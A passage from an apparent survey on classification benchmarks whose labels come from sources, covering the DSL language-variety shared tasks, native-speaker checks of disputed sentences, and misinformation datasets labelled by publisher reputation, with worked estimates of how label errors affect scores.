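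Most theory on these kinds of error is about training. Su found much less work on testing with wrong labels, and *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) makes a similar point about labels taken from catalogue records. The training results still matter because they show when a program can learn the target category from source labels and when it will learn the labels' mistakes.

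When label errors depend only on the true category, the usual condition is that the two error rates add up to less than 1. Diochnos notes that one rate can then exceed one half. A label will still be more common among the items it correctly describes than among the others. According to *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), earlier researchers had shown that training with weights that reflect the error rates can find the best classifier under such errors.

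*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that when the error rates are unknown, the data determine the best classifier only if there are two equally common categories. That classifier assigns an item to a category if the item is more likely than average to have that category's label. A test of British and American English could qualify if its true categories were balanced and its label errors did not depend on the text, but a test of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian could not, because it has three categories.

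Errors that depend on the text need a stricter condition. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 for every possible item, because an average could hide types of text whose labels are usually wrong. Source labels can easily break this condition. For example, if most American baseball reports came from Yahoo's UK site, their labels would usually be wrong, and more training data from the same sites would reinforce the mistake.

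Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, study this kind of error without such a condition. They show that ordinary training, which looks for the model that disagrees with the fewest labels, loses accuracy at most in proportion to the amount of label error. In the worst case, no other method can avoid a loss of that order. They conclude that reliable learning requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. *Label Noise* (2024) extends the analysis to more than two categories and finds that ignoring the errors during training is close to the best strategy in the worst case. Both papers measure accuracy against correct labels, which a source-labelled benchmark may not have.

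### What 52.4% could mean

The best closed-track score for English in 2014 was 52.4%. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong, and those errors were unrelated to the program's errors, the corrected accuracy would be (0.524 − 0.25) / 0.5, or about 55%. Without the assumption that the errors were unrelated, true accuracy could be at most 77.4%. A perfect program would have scored 75%, so errors in the test labels alone would not explain such a low score. The other possible explanations are wrong labels in the training data and the difficulty of telling the two varieties apart.

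This is only an illustration, because it is unclear whether the published scores were computed with labels corrected in the manual check. If the organisers corrected every wrong label, e is zero and the score needs no adjustment.

Wrong training labels do the most damage when they follow a pattern. For purely random errors, Diochnos gives a formula for how many training examples are enough to learn a good classifier, provided the learner chooses from a finite list of rules that includes the correct one. The formula gives four times as many examples when 25% of the labels are wrong as when almost none are. Patterned errors are harder to overcome with more data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates that mislabelling 3.5% of the training items at random lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 0.1 points, while swapping the same share between easily confused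 categories lowered it by about 1.3. The English programs that scored well below 50% in 2014 had probably learned patterned errors.

### Sentences with no evidence either way

Part of the real difficulty comes from indeterminate items such as *O jogo começa às nove*. Suppose a share u of a balanced two-category test contains no evidence either way, half of these items have each label, and all the other labels are correct. A model that uses only evidence about the category can match every label on the remaining items, but on the indeterminate ones it can do no better than guess. The highest measured accuracy it can expect is

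(1 − u) + u/2 = 1 − u/2

If the 40% of sampled English sentences that left the two native speakers unsure were truly indeterminate, a perfect reader could expect to score at most 80%, even with no wrong labels. If a further 25% of the test sentences were determinate but wrongly labelled, that would fall to 55%, close to the best closed-track score. Wrong test labels and missing markers could therefore together account for most of the low English score, if the organisers scored against the original labels. The 40% estimate is rough because it comes from two people and a small sample.

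A model can score above the ceiling of 1 − u/2 by using source cues. The best Portuguese score in 2014, 95.6%, would be above it if more than about 9% of the test sentences were indeterminate. That share can't be worked out from the score, but native speakers could find it by reading the sentences.

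## Native speakers and the disputed sentences, 2015 to 2016

Two teams showed native speakers sentences from the 2015 version of the DSL Corpus Collection, but only those where a program's answer differed from the source label. Later papers have cited the results as if they described the whole benchmark.

### One program's Portuguese errors

Ács, Grad-Gyenge and Rodrigues de Rezende Oliveira (2015), in *A two-level classifier for discriminating similar languages*, describe their entry in the 2015 competition, a program that matched 92.9% of the Portuguese labels. They gave the 152 Portuguese sentences it misclassified to two Brazilians, who could answer Brazilian, European or Unknown. They included Unknown to discourage guessing.

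Both annotators chose the benchmark's label for only 22 sentences, or 14%. They also agreed little with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (a version of the statistic for two annotators) of 0.28. Goutte and colleagues later gave the total number of sentences as 52, which would make the share 42%. The 52 must be a mistake, because an accuracy of 92.9% on 2,000 test sentences implies about 142 errors.

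Ács and colleagues took the result as a sign that programs had very little room to improve. They may have been right about Portuguese, where a stronger team's best entry with the same training data reached only 92.7%. But the count of 22 doesn't show what was wrong with the other 130 sentences. A sentence that both annotators called Unknown is probably indeterminate, one that both assigned to the other variety probably has the wrong label, and one they disagreed on may just be hard. Ács and colleagues do not report how many sentences fell into each group.

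### Twelve hard sentences per group

Goutte and colleagues began with 22 entries to the 2015 competition and compared their answers on all 14,000 test sentences. The most common answer for each sentence matched the benchmark's label 96.04% of the time, slightly more often than the best single entry did. They also calculated the accuracy of an "oracle", which counts a sentence as correct if at least one entry gave the benchmark's label. The oracle reached 99.83%, leaving only 24 sentences that every entry got wrong. Sixteen of these were from the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian group, five were Spanish and three were Portuguese.

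The oracle was meant to estimate the highest accuracy programs could reach, but it is far too lenient for that. If 22 people chose between Brazilian and European Portuguese by tossing coins, at least one would match the label on almost every sentence. A second measure, which requires the label to be among the two most common answers, gave 99.47%. It is hardly stricter when a group has only two varieties, since a single vote can put the label in second place. Neither figure shows that one program could come close to 99% accuracy, or that 99% of the labels are right.

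The team then showed native speakers twelve sentences from each of the three hardest groups. For Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, it used sentences that every entry had missed. Portuguese and Spanish had too few of these, so it added sentences on which the most common answer was wrong. The last row of the table is calculated from the percentages the paper gives for each sentence.

| | Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian | Portuguese | Spanish |
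|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences missed by all 22 entries | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Annotators | 1 Bosnian, 2 Croatians, 3 Serbians | 8 Brazilians, 2 Portuguese | 15 Argentinians, 2 Spaniards |
| Agreement expected from guessing | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean agreement with the source label | 16.66% | 67.50% | 54.90% |
| Range across annotators | 8.33% to 25% | 25% to 91.66% | 16.66% to 83.33% |
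| Sentences on which most annotators chose the source label | 1 | 9 | 6 |

The Portuguese result generally supports the source labels. The programs' answers had mostly differed from these twelve labels, but most annotators agreed with nine of them, and the annotators split evenly on a tenth. In Spanish, all 17 annotators correctly assigned one passage to Spain, although the programs' most common answer was wrong. The passage contains *os*, an informal plural "you" that Spaniards use and Argentinians do not, which is probably how the annotators recognized it.

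Annotators agreed with the source labels for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian half as often as they would have by guessing. No annotator chose the source label for five of the twelve sentences, whereas six people guessing among three languages would all miss about one sentence in twelve. Goutte and colleagues attribute the low score partly to the presence of a third language. The sentences were also selected more strictly than in the other groups, since every program had missed all twelve.

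Wrong labels would explain why both people and programs rejected them. The team acknowledged that a few of these labels might be wrong but could neither confirm nor rule this out, and it kept the source labels for practical reasons. Another possible explanation is that the annotators were reluctant to answer "Bosnian". All twelve sentences were labelled Bosnian or Croatian, and only one of the six annotators was Bosnian.

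### The sentence about Bruno Neves

One of the Portuguese sentences describes Bruno Neves as a 25-year-old midfielder who played the previous season for Grêmio, "do Brasil", and had also played for Fluminense and Cruzeiro. All three clubs are Brazilian, but the source label is European Portuguese. All eight Brazilians agreed with the label, while both speakers from Portugal answered Brazilian.

The wording supports the Brazilians' judgment. The sentence uses *médio* for "midfielder" and *época* for "season", where a Brazilian reporter would write *meia* or *meio-campista* and *temporada*. The phrase *do Brasil* also suggests a foreign newspaper, since most Brazilian readers already know where Grêmio plays. Goutte and colleagues think that the Brazilians noticed the unfamiliar vocabulary. *Médio* and *época* were ordinary words to the speakers from Portugal, who may not have known that Brazilians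 use others. They probably relied on the club names, which had also caused the programs' errors.

The team concluded more generally that people are better at recognising when a text is not in their own variety than when it is. This makes sense, because a marker stands out most to a reader who would have used a different word. The evidence is thin, though, as only two Portuguese speakers took part and the paper discusses only this example in detail.

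If the conclusion is right, the mix of nationalities can change the score. Agreement on the Neves sentence was 80% because eight of the ten annotators were Brazilian. If five had come from each country and each nationality had answered as it did, agreement would have been 50% and the vote would have been tied. The two annotators in the earlier study were both Brazilian, so they may have been better at spotting European sentences than at confirming Brazilian ones.

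### What the agreement figures measure

The twelve Portuguese sentences make up 0.6% of the Portuguese test set, and the team chose them because programs had failed on them. Human agreement with the labels on the other 99.4% could be much higher. *Common Ground, Diverse Roots* (Lopetegui, Riabi and Seddah, 2024) cites the Spanish figure of 54.90% as evidence that single labels are difficult even for human annotators, but does not mention how the sentences were chosen. Zampieri and colleagues, who later organised a much larger annotation effort, describe both studies as evaluations of native speakers on the collection and infer that many of its sentences have no marker. That may be true, but the number of such sentences can't be estimated from either study.

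The selection also leaves out some of the most important sentences, those where a program matched the label for a bad reason. For example, a program might correctly label a sentence European because it mentions Lisbon, even though the sentence has no marker. Or it might have learned to repeat the wrong label on a republished article. No annotator in either study would have seen these sentences. The disputed sentences also exaggerate how hard a typical sentence is.

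Both teams also scored people against the disputed labels, so an annotator who correctly recognised a mislabelled sentence was counted as wrong. The reported 67.50% agreement on the twelve Portuguese sentences could therefore reflect either wrong labels or annotators' difficulty with the task. Mean agreement would be 66.7% if four labels were wrong and every annotator recognised every sentence correctly, or if every label were right but annotators could recognise only four sentences and guessed on the other eight.

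Agreement among the annotators helps separate these explanations because it does not depend on the labels. Perfect readers would all give the same answer, even if the label were wrong. Based on the percentages for each sentence, two randomly chosen annotators gave the same answer only 61% of the time in both Portuguese and Spanish. With two possible answers, chance agreement is at least 50%, so Fleiss' kappa is at most about 0.23 for Portuguese and 0.22 for Spanish. Wrong labels alone cannot explain such low agreement. For many of these sentences, the annotators must have found the evidence weak or conflicting, or lacked the knowledge to use it.

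### Removing the names

The Neves sentence shows how a name can mislead a program, but names usually help. A text that mentions Brazilian politicians probably comes from a Brazilian newspaper. *Overview of the DSL Shared Task 2015* (Zampieri, Tan and colleagues, 2015) describes how the organisers measured this effect with two test sets, each with 1,000 sentences per category. In one set, they replaced named entities, such as the names of people, places and companies, with a placeholder.

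*Language Identification using Classifier Ensembles* (Malmasi and Dras, 2015) describes the program that was most accurate in both tests among those trained only on the official data. The program combined several classifiers, each trained on one kind of feature, such as single words or runs of four characters. Its accuracy was 95.54% on the ordinary sentences and 94.01% on those without names. The two sets contained different sentences, so chance could explain some of the 1.53-point gap, but with 14,000 sentences in each set, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.3 points.

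The average loss of 1.5 points may understate how much names mattered for some groups, because it includes several that were easy with or without them. In *Experiments in Discriminating Similar Languages*, Goutte and Léger (2015) report each group's scores for their first entry in the track limited to the official training data.

| Group | With names | Without names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
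| Portuguese | 92.40% | 86.75% | −5.65 |
| Spanish | 89.40% | 85.20% | −4.20 |
| Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian | 88.53% | 87.00% | −1.53 |
| Indonesian, Malay | 99.30% | 98.80% | −0.50 |
| Czech, Slovak | 99.95% | 100% | +0.05 |
| Bulgarian, Macedonian | 99.95% | 100% | +0.05 |
| All categories | 94.82% | 93.01% | −1.81 |

Portuguese errors rose by almost three quarters, from 152 to 265. The two national varieties of Portuguese differ less in wording than Czech and Slovak do, so a program would probably rely more on names to tell them apart.

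These falls may overstate how much the programs relied on names. Goutte and Léger used different features for the second test set, and they had no examples of sentences with placeholders before the test, so their program had learned from text with names. When King and colleagues removed most capitalised words from both the training and the test sentences in 2014, Portuguese accuracy fell by only about three points.

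The 2015 organisers inferred from the modest overall loss of accuracy that similar languages have distinctive properties that programs can learn. The Czech and Slovak scores strongly support this. For Portuguese and Spanish, an accuracy of over 85% without names shows that programs had other useful evidence, but some of it may not have been linguistic. Ordinary topic words and a newspaper's habits of phrasing remained in the text. The placeholders also hid many names that reveal a text's subject but not its publisher, so the loss does not measure reliance on source cues.

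### Training on other sources

The organisers had tested the effect of names partly because of surprising results in the 2014 open track. Training on outside text had lowered King and colleagues' score by 7.3 points and Lui and colleagues' score by 3.8.

The first of these results comes close to a held-out-source test. King's team collected text from one newspaper for each language or variety, such as *O Estado de S. Paulo* for Brazilian Portuguese and *Correio da Manhã* for European Portuguese. Programs trained on part of this collection did well on other parts of it but worse on the benchmark's sentences. Even a large amount of the new text never raised accuracy on the benchmark above what the official training data gave. One would expect this if the programs had learned the style and subjects of particular newspapers along with the language.

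The other team's fall of 3.8 points understates the difference between its training sets. Its 88.0% score came from a vote among five programs, three of which were trained on the official data. The two trained only on outside text had macro F1 scores of 0.767 and 0.703, compared with 0.918 for the team's best program trained on the official data. The programs also used different methods, so the training text may not account for the whole gap.

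Some of the outside text was a poor match for news. The program that scored 0.703 learned from existing collections that included film subtitles, software messages and proceedings of the European Parliament. The parliamentary text has no Brazilian counterpart, so a program could have learned to treat formal political language as a sign of European Portuguese. A lower score on news would then have more to do with genre than with any newspaper's house style.

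In 2015, Goutte and Léger added the 2014 collection to their training data, and their best overall accuracy rose from 95.24% to 95.65%. Extra data can therefore help when it comes from the same collections as the test. The gain is consistent with programs learning source cues, but the old and new data also shared a genre and covered similar subjects.

A program's accuracy can fall sharply on new text from the same sources if the text differs in other ways. Goutte and colleagues ran the winning 2014 program on the 2015 sentences from the same five language groups, and its accuracy dropped from 95.70% to 90.15%. The organisers had drawn both sets from the same sources, but the 2015 texts had at most 100 words, while some of the earlier ones had several hundred. Malmasi and Dras's program, trained on the shorter texts, lost only about two points between the two tests, from 96.31% to 94.33%.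 A mismatch in length therefore probably caused most of the older program's loss, and a similar mismatch could account for some of the 7.3 points that King's team lost with outside data.

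## News articles labelled by their publisher, 2017 to 2025

Researchers who train programs to detect misinformation also use source labels, but a newspaper's reputation predicts the accuracy of an article less reliably than the newspaper's country predicts the article's language variety.

### From a publisher's rating to an article's label

Rashkin and colleagues released one of the first large collections of news articles labelled by publisher in 2017. Rashkin's project page, *Fact Checking*, lists seven unreliable publishers under three types of news.

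| Type of news | Publishers | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Satire | *The Onion*, *The Borowitz Report*, *Clickhole* | 14,985 |
| Hoax | *American News*, *DC Gazette* | 12,047 |
| Propaganda | *Natural News*, *Activist Report* | 33,449 |

The team took articles of a fourth type, trusted news, from Gigaword, an archive of newswire text. It labelled articles by publisher rather than judging them one by one, so an article counts as a hoax if it appeared in *American News* or the *DC Gazette*.

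The NELA-GT datasets apply the same idea to many more publishers. For the 2018 edition, Nørregaard and colleagues collected 713,534 articles from 194 outlets over ten months. They also gathered outlet ratings from eight sources, including NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to assess news sites, and Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers for accuracy and political leaning. Of the 194 outlets, 154 had a rating from at least one source. The ratings are in a table with one row per outlet, so a researcher who wants labelled articles gives each article its outlet's rating.

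They labelled articles by publisher because experts need a long time to check an article, while many machine-learning methods need thousands of labelled examples. By the time the experts finish, the news has changed. Fact-checkers also concentrate on stories already getting attention, which leaves out most of what a publisher prints. The Drudge Report, a popular site with a mixed record for accuracy, received only 4% of its visits through social media, so a dataset of widely shared stories would underrepresent it. An article can also mislead without a false statement, for example by leaving out context, and a true-or-false label would not show this.

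Ratings of publishers measure more than accuracy. NewsGuard awards up to 100 points across nine criteria, and an outlet needs 60 to pass. It awards 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, and up to 25 for disclosing the site's owners, marking advertising, naming the people in charge and identifying writers. An outlet that failed only the criterion on false content would therefore pass with 78 points, and one that published nothing false could fail because of its headlines, handling of corrections and lack of disclosure. The score may be a sensible guide to a publisher, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of individual articles.

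### Articles that people had checked

Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, tested whether a program trained on articles labelled by their publishers' reputations could classify individual articles. They trained it on single-word frequencies in a balanced selection from Rashkin's corpus. It reached an F1 of 0.96 on the development articles and 0.75 on the test articles, compared with the 0.91 and 0.65 that Rashkin and colleagues had reported for their own program.

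The training and test articles came from different publishers, which probably explains much of the fall. Since the corpus has only two hoax publishers, each set can contain only one of them. A program trained on one hoax publisher cannot distinguish the features of hoaxes from the features of that website.

Both scores measure agreement with source labels. Torabi Asr and Taboada took human-verified labels from articles that fact-checkers had assessed. One set had 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election, which BuzzFeed had collected from three left-wing, three right-wing and three mainstream Facebook pages. BuzzFeed's raters found 1,090 of them mostly true, 170 a mixture of true and false, 64 mostly false, and 56 without factual content. Although six of the nine pages were partisan, only 17% of the articles contained substantial falsehoods.

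A second set came from Snopes, a website that investigates rumours. Torabi Asr and Taboada automatically collected about 4,000 articles that its pages linked to, then had people examine 312 of them. Only 145 spread the claim that Snopes had investigated, and most of the others gave background. The first two annotators disagreed about the role of 146 articles, and a third decided. Labelling the articles from the links alone would have given more than half of them a verdict on a claim they did not spread, even if Snopes had judged every claim correctly.

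Torabi Asr and Taboada chart how often the program gave each of its four answers on the checked articles, but they do not give a single score. For the election articles, its most common answer was "hoax", even for those that the raters had found mostly true. It did better on the Snopes articles, which covered many subjects. There, its "hoax" and "propaganda" answers often coincided with a verdict of false. The program also did poorly on a third set, 360 satirical and legitimate articles on matched topics. Its answers apparently depended heavily on an article's subject matter.

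The program's answers were associated with the human verdicts in every set, so it had learned something useful from publishers' reputations. The comparison puts the program at a slight disadvantage because the two kinds of label don't correspond. For example, a strongly partisan but accurate article doesn't clearly fit satire, hoax, propaganda or trusted news.

### The hyperpartisan news competition

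*SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that offered a more direct comparison. Teams had to identify hyperpartisan news, meaning articles that ignore opposing views or attack them fiercely. The two test sets used the same two categories, but people labelled the articles in one set, while labels in the other were based on the publisher.

For the first set, three annotators rated each article on a five-point scale. The organisers removed articles with low agreement or an overall rating of "not sure", leaving 645 for training and 628 for testing. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.5, so these labels were far from certain. The publisher labels came from two lists, by BuzzFeed and Media Bias/Fact Check. Each list covered several hundred publishers, and they differed on only nine. The publisher-labelled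 set had 600,000 articles for training, 150,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing.

One team achieved the best accuracy on the human-verified labels, 82.2%, and another achieved the best on the publisher labels, 70.6%.

| Team | Human-verified labels | Publisher labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bertha von Suttner | 82.2% (1st) | 64.3% (8th) |
| Dick Preston | 80.3% (5th) | 51.4% (27th) |
| Joseph Rouletabille | 72.5% (21st) | 68.0% (2nd) |
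| Tintin | 65.6% (27th) | 70.6% (1st) |
| Brenda Starr | 57.5% (36th) | 66.4% (3rd) |

The results list scores on both sets for 28 teams. The rank correlation between the two rankings is only 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Wrong labels can reverse a ranking, as the worked examples showed, but other causes may have contributed here. The organisers list each team's best submission on each set, and the two might come from different programs. Most teams had also concentrated on the human-verified labels.

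The organisers had put different publishers in the training and test sets, so Tintin did not win by recognising publishers. It may have learned features that partisan publishers share even in their neutral articles. Such features help predict a publisher's rating but are misleading for judging individual articles.

Bertha von Suttner's program scored 64.3% against the publisher labels. If it was right about 82.2% of the articles in both sets, and its errors were unrelated to the label errors, then about 28% of the publisher labels were wrong. This is a rough estimate, and the true share could well be lower, because the organisers had made the human-verified set easier by removing doubtful articles.

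The publisher labels were also disappointing for training. The winning team used the 645 human-verified articles and found no way to benefit from the 600,000 labelled by publisher. Kiesel and colleagues suggest that the publisher labels were wrong for the most instructive articles, such as a balanced report from a partisan site, which could teach a program to separate partisanship from a publisher's style. Three teams tried to remove mislabelled articles by discarding those whose publisher label contradicted the prediction of a program trained on the smaller set. Another team improved its results by using the large set to learn how words are used in news, which hardly depends on the labels.

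### Testing on publishers the program has not seen

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) investigated what programs learn from these collections. They trained a simple program on the words in headlines and identified the words that influenced it most. In FakeNewsNet, a dataset built from fact-checking websites, the words for unreliable news included *trump*, *brad*, *pitt* and *jenner*, and those for reliable news included *season*, *awards* and *the*. The simple program was correct about 78% of the time, and a much larger language model that was also given the articles reached only 81%.

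Those words reflect how someone chose the articles rather than who published them. Fact-checkers had investigated many celebrity rumours, so a celebrity's name became a sign that an article was false. Checking individual articles doesn't prevent this kind of bias.

The words were closer to source cues in r/Fakeddit, a dataset of posts from the discussion site Reddit, labelled by where they appeared. They included *psbattle*, a tag for photo-editing contests, and *mrw*, short for "my reaction when". The simple program scored 86.9% on this dataset, slightly above the 86.4% that the dataset's makers reported for a large language model.

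Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the 2018 NELA articles into training and test sets. The usual way is to assign articles at random, so that most publishers appear in both sets. In a held-out-source test, researchers instead assign each publisher, with all its articles, to one set or the other. Recognising a by-line from Infowars, a conspiracy site, helps a model classify test articles under the random division, but not if Infowars appears only in the training set.

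In a third test, the team used the random division but shuffled the ratings among publishers. Each publisher still had one label for all its articles, but the label no longer had anything to do with reliability, so a program could do well only by recognising publishers. Guessing would give 50% in every column. RoBERTa, the more powerful program, is a language model trained in advance on large amounts of text.

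| Program and input | Random division | Held-out publishers | Random division, shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based program, headline | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

RoBERTa scored almost as well on meaningless ratings as on real ones when it was given the whole article, so the 96.9% is almost no evidence that it could recognise unreliable news. The 80.4% is better evidence, because to reach it RoBERTa had to learn something that applied to new publishers.

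The 16.5-point fall is not an exact measure of how much RoBERTa relied on recognising publishers, because new publishers also bring new subjects and writing styles, which make the task harder for any program. The figure is an average over five divisions, with results ranging from below 60% to above 90%. RoBERTa did better on publishers that resembled training publishers with the same rating, but Zhou and colleagues measured that resemblance with RoBERTa's own representation of the articles, so the finding is partly circular.

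The 80.4% may also reflect something other than reliability. Unreliable publishers may share an excited tone or favour certain subjects, and a program can use these to classify articles without checking whether they are true. RoBERTa's correct answers were more often about sport, and its errors were more often about politics, where misinformation matters more.

A held-out-source test is still a large improvement on a random division, and its only drawback is that it limits the choice of articles. A 2022 corpus of French national varieties also uses different sources for training and testing. The labels in the NELA data are less of a problem if the target category is the publisher's reliability. When Zhou and colleagues took a majority vote over each unseen publisher's articles, RoBERTa classified 87.8% of publishers correctly from headlines alone, compared with 69.3% for always choosing the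 more common rating.

### Wrong labels and copied articles

Holding out publishers changes what a program can learn, but the test labels still come from the publishers' ratings. Zhou and colleagues cite a September 2018 *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was accurate and closely resembled the BBC's coverage, but it was labelled "unreliable" because Media Bias/Fact Check gave the *Daily Mail* a low rating for factual reporting. A program that classified the report as reliable would be marked wrong, whether or not its training data included *Daily Mail* articles.

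If a fifth of the labels were wrong in this way, a perfect judge of articles would score 80% on the held-out-source test, about the same as RoBERTa. Someone would have to read the articles to tell the two apart.

Copied articles cause another problem that separating publishers does not solve. Horne, Khedr and Adalı, in *Sampling the News Producers*, searched for copies in NELA2017, an earlier collection of about 136,000 political articles from 92 outlets. They compared the words of every pair of articles from different outlets within two-week periods. They picked out pairs with a similarity above 0.90, which were nearly identical, and used the publication times to see which article appeared first.

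Mainstream outlets mostly copied from the Associated Press, and conspiracy sites mostly from one another. The two groups sometimes overlapped. In some periods, Fox News and Infowars published the same text, and Infowars also ran articles from the Russian state broadcaster RT without credit. Publication times show only which outlet was first, so two outlets with the same text may both have copied it from a third. The method also misses partly rewritten articles.

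CBS, PBS, Fox News and Breitbart all reprinted complete Associated Press reports, with credit. A dataset that rates Breitbart as unreliable and PBS as reliable would give conflicting labels to a report that both reprinted. If PBS is in the training set and CBS in the test set, a program may also be tested on an article it was trained on. *SemEval 2019 Task 4*, the notes on the hyperpartisan dataset's trial data, states that an article may appear several times if several publishers ran it, and that the final version will correct this.

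Searching for repeated headlines would miss copies with new headlines. Horne and colleagues give an example in which Fox News ran an Associated Press report about a White House "name gaffe" almost unchanged, under a new headline about Chinese scholars who "rip White House staff".

### Annotators who could not see the publisher

Human labels can also reflect a publisher's reputation if the annotators know where an article came from. In *Czech-ing the News*, Boháček, Bravanský and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of outlets and authors with placeholders before journalism students rated 10,197 articles from 60 Czech websites. The students looked for faults such as clickbait headlines, missing sources and logical fallacies, and sorted the articles into four classes from "trustworthy" to "manipulative". They could also leave an article unclassified, which a publisher's rating does not allow,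 and did so for 731 articles.

The results partly support source labels. Most articles from the state-owned media were trustworthy, and most from known disinformation sites were misleading or manipulative. Articles from other publishers, including private news sites and outlets with a clear political position, were more mixed, so one label per publisher would have been wrong for many of them.

The best program reached an average F1 of 0.53, although the random division let it train and test on the same websites. The task was harder than the one on the NELA data, where RoBERTa scored 96.9%, because the program had to choose among four classes instead of two and the middle ones were hard to separate. The students also found it difficult. Their kappa of 0.615 on a shared sample implies that two students chose the same class about 70% of the time. Most of the other articles had only one reader,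 and the average reading took three minutes.

Boháček and colleagues deliberately left the truth of an article's claims out of the labels, since checking it would have required outside evidence. A false story with a named author and a calm tone could therefore count as trustworthy. Unlike a publisher's rating, the students' labels describe the article itself, but they cover the quality of its presentation rather than its accuracy.

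Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024) also hid the publishers in *Exposing propaganda*, a smaller study of French articles mentioning Russia or Ukraine. They mixed 48 articles from national newspapers with 48 from five sites that expert agencies had identified as sources of propaganda, and removed the web addresses. Six annotators, including the study's designers, then decided which of 11 descriptions, such as "exaggeration", "propaganda" and "adequate sources", applied to each article.

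They applied ten of the descriptions at clearly different rates to the two groups and never called a newspaper article fake news, so people could see a real difference without the web address. Five articles still named their publisher in the text and 11 broke off at a paywall, but the main differences remained when the team excluded them. The five propaganda sites were extreme cases, though. All had appeared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and such sites probably publish more uniform material than an ordinary partisan newspaper.

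Programs trained on a larger collection with source labels reached 99.7% accuracy in both French and English. Faye and colleagues were suspicious of this near-perfect score. In the French articles, the spelling *Kiev* was more common on the propaganda sites and *Kyiv* in the newspapers. The word *lire*, "read", was also typical of the newspapers, possibly because of links inviting people to read another article. A publisher's spelling rule may reflect its politics, but it applies to accurate and inaccurate articles alike. The team divided the articles at random, so the 99.7% includes whatever the programs gained from recognising the sites.

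### The case for noisy labels at scale

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, accept that publisher labels are often wrong for single articles but defend using them in their benchmark, misinfo-general, which tests how well programs perform on news unlike their training data. For this purpose, they argue, size and variety matter more than the accuracy of each label. Datasets of individually checked articles tend to be small, to favour obvious or popular falsehoods, and to leave out opinion pieces that nobody can verify. Many combine checked false stories with true ones from a few mainstream publishers, so half of their labels are also source labels.

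The benchmark has 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, taken from the NELA collections for 2017 to 2022. Verhoeven and colleagues replaced the old ratings with newer ones from Media Bias/Fact Check, which is run by volunteers but agrees well with professional fact-checkers. They masked publishers' references to themselves and removed news aggregators and about 1.5 million duplicates. They compared full texts within each publisher but only headlines and web addresses across publishers, so copies of an agency report with different headlines could remain.

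They then trained a language model repeatedly, withholding one kind of news each time, and tested it on both the withheld kind and the kinds it was trained on. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, so 0 is chance.

| Withheld from training | Familiar news | Withheld news |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random division) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
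| The least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Publishers rated "questionable" | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Testing on new publishers lowered the score by about 0.1, but testing on a new political leaning lowered it by much more. An ordinary held-out-source test can miss this weakness because publishers of every leaning usually appear in both the training and test sets.

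When the team trained on only the most prolific publisher with each type of rating, the loss on unseen publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5, even though hundreds of thousands of training articles remained. This is good evidence for their view that having many publishers is worth some noise in the labels. It also suggests that scores from datasets with only a few publishers, such as Rashkin's, are a poor guide to performance on new publishers.

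The defence depends on the stated but untested assumption that a change in the news which lowers scores on publisher labels would also lower them on article labels. This is plausible if the label error rate is similar for familiar and withheld news. But if right-leaning publishers have more wrong labels than others, some of the fall from 0.56 to 0.19 comes from those errors.

A small manual check suggests the error rate may be high. The team read 157 articles from different types of publisher and judged whether each one, taken alone, broke journalistic norms. Thirty articles probably or certainly did, and 26 of those came from publishers rated as questionable or as sources of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The paper does not say how many of the 157 articles came from each type of publisher. If half came from unreliable publishers, about two thirds of those articles would have seemed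 credible, contrary to their labels. Some of these may have contained false claims that a reader could not detect without checking.

To test whether their model was simply recognising publishers, Verhoeven and colleagues also trained it to name the publisher of each article. It scored 0.18 on this task, compared with 0.46 for reliability. They conclude that recognising publishers cannot fully explain the model's performance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because choosing among hundreds of publishers is much harder than remembering which of two labels goes with a familiar style. They also kept most of the model's weights fixed, which limited what it could memorise. Shuffling the ratings, as Zhou and colleagues did, would have been a closer comparison.

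A later version of the paper adds tests of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. On a sample of 28,000 articles, DeepSeek Reasoner scored 0.52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the specially trained model. Their reasoning often mentioned publishers quoted in the articles and what was already known about them. Holding out publishers from the benchmark's training set does not prevent this, because the models' own training data already covered many of them. A fairer test would use publishers founded after a model was trained, but the newest articles in misinfo-general date from 2022.

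## Human labels for the same sentences: DSL-TL, 2023 to 2024

In 2015 and 2016, native speakers read only those sentences from the DSL Corpus Collection that programs had misclassified, so their answers could not show how many of the collection's source labels were doubtful. Estimating that number requires a random sample. Zampieri and colleagues drew one, paid people to label it, and released the result as DSL-TL, short for "Discriminating between Similar Languages – True Labels".

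### Collecting the labels

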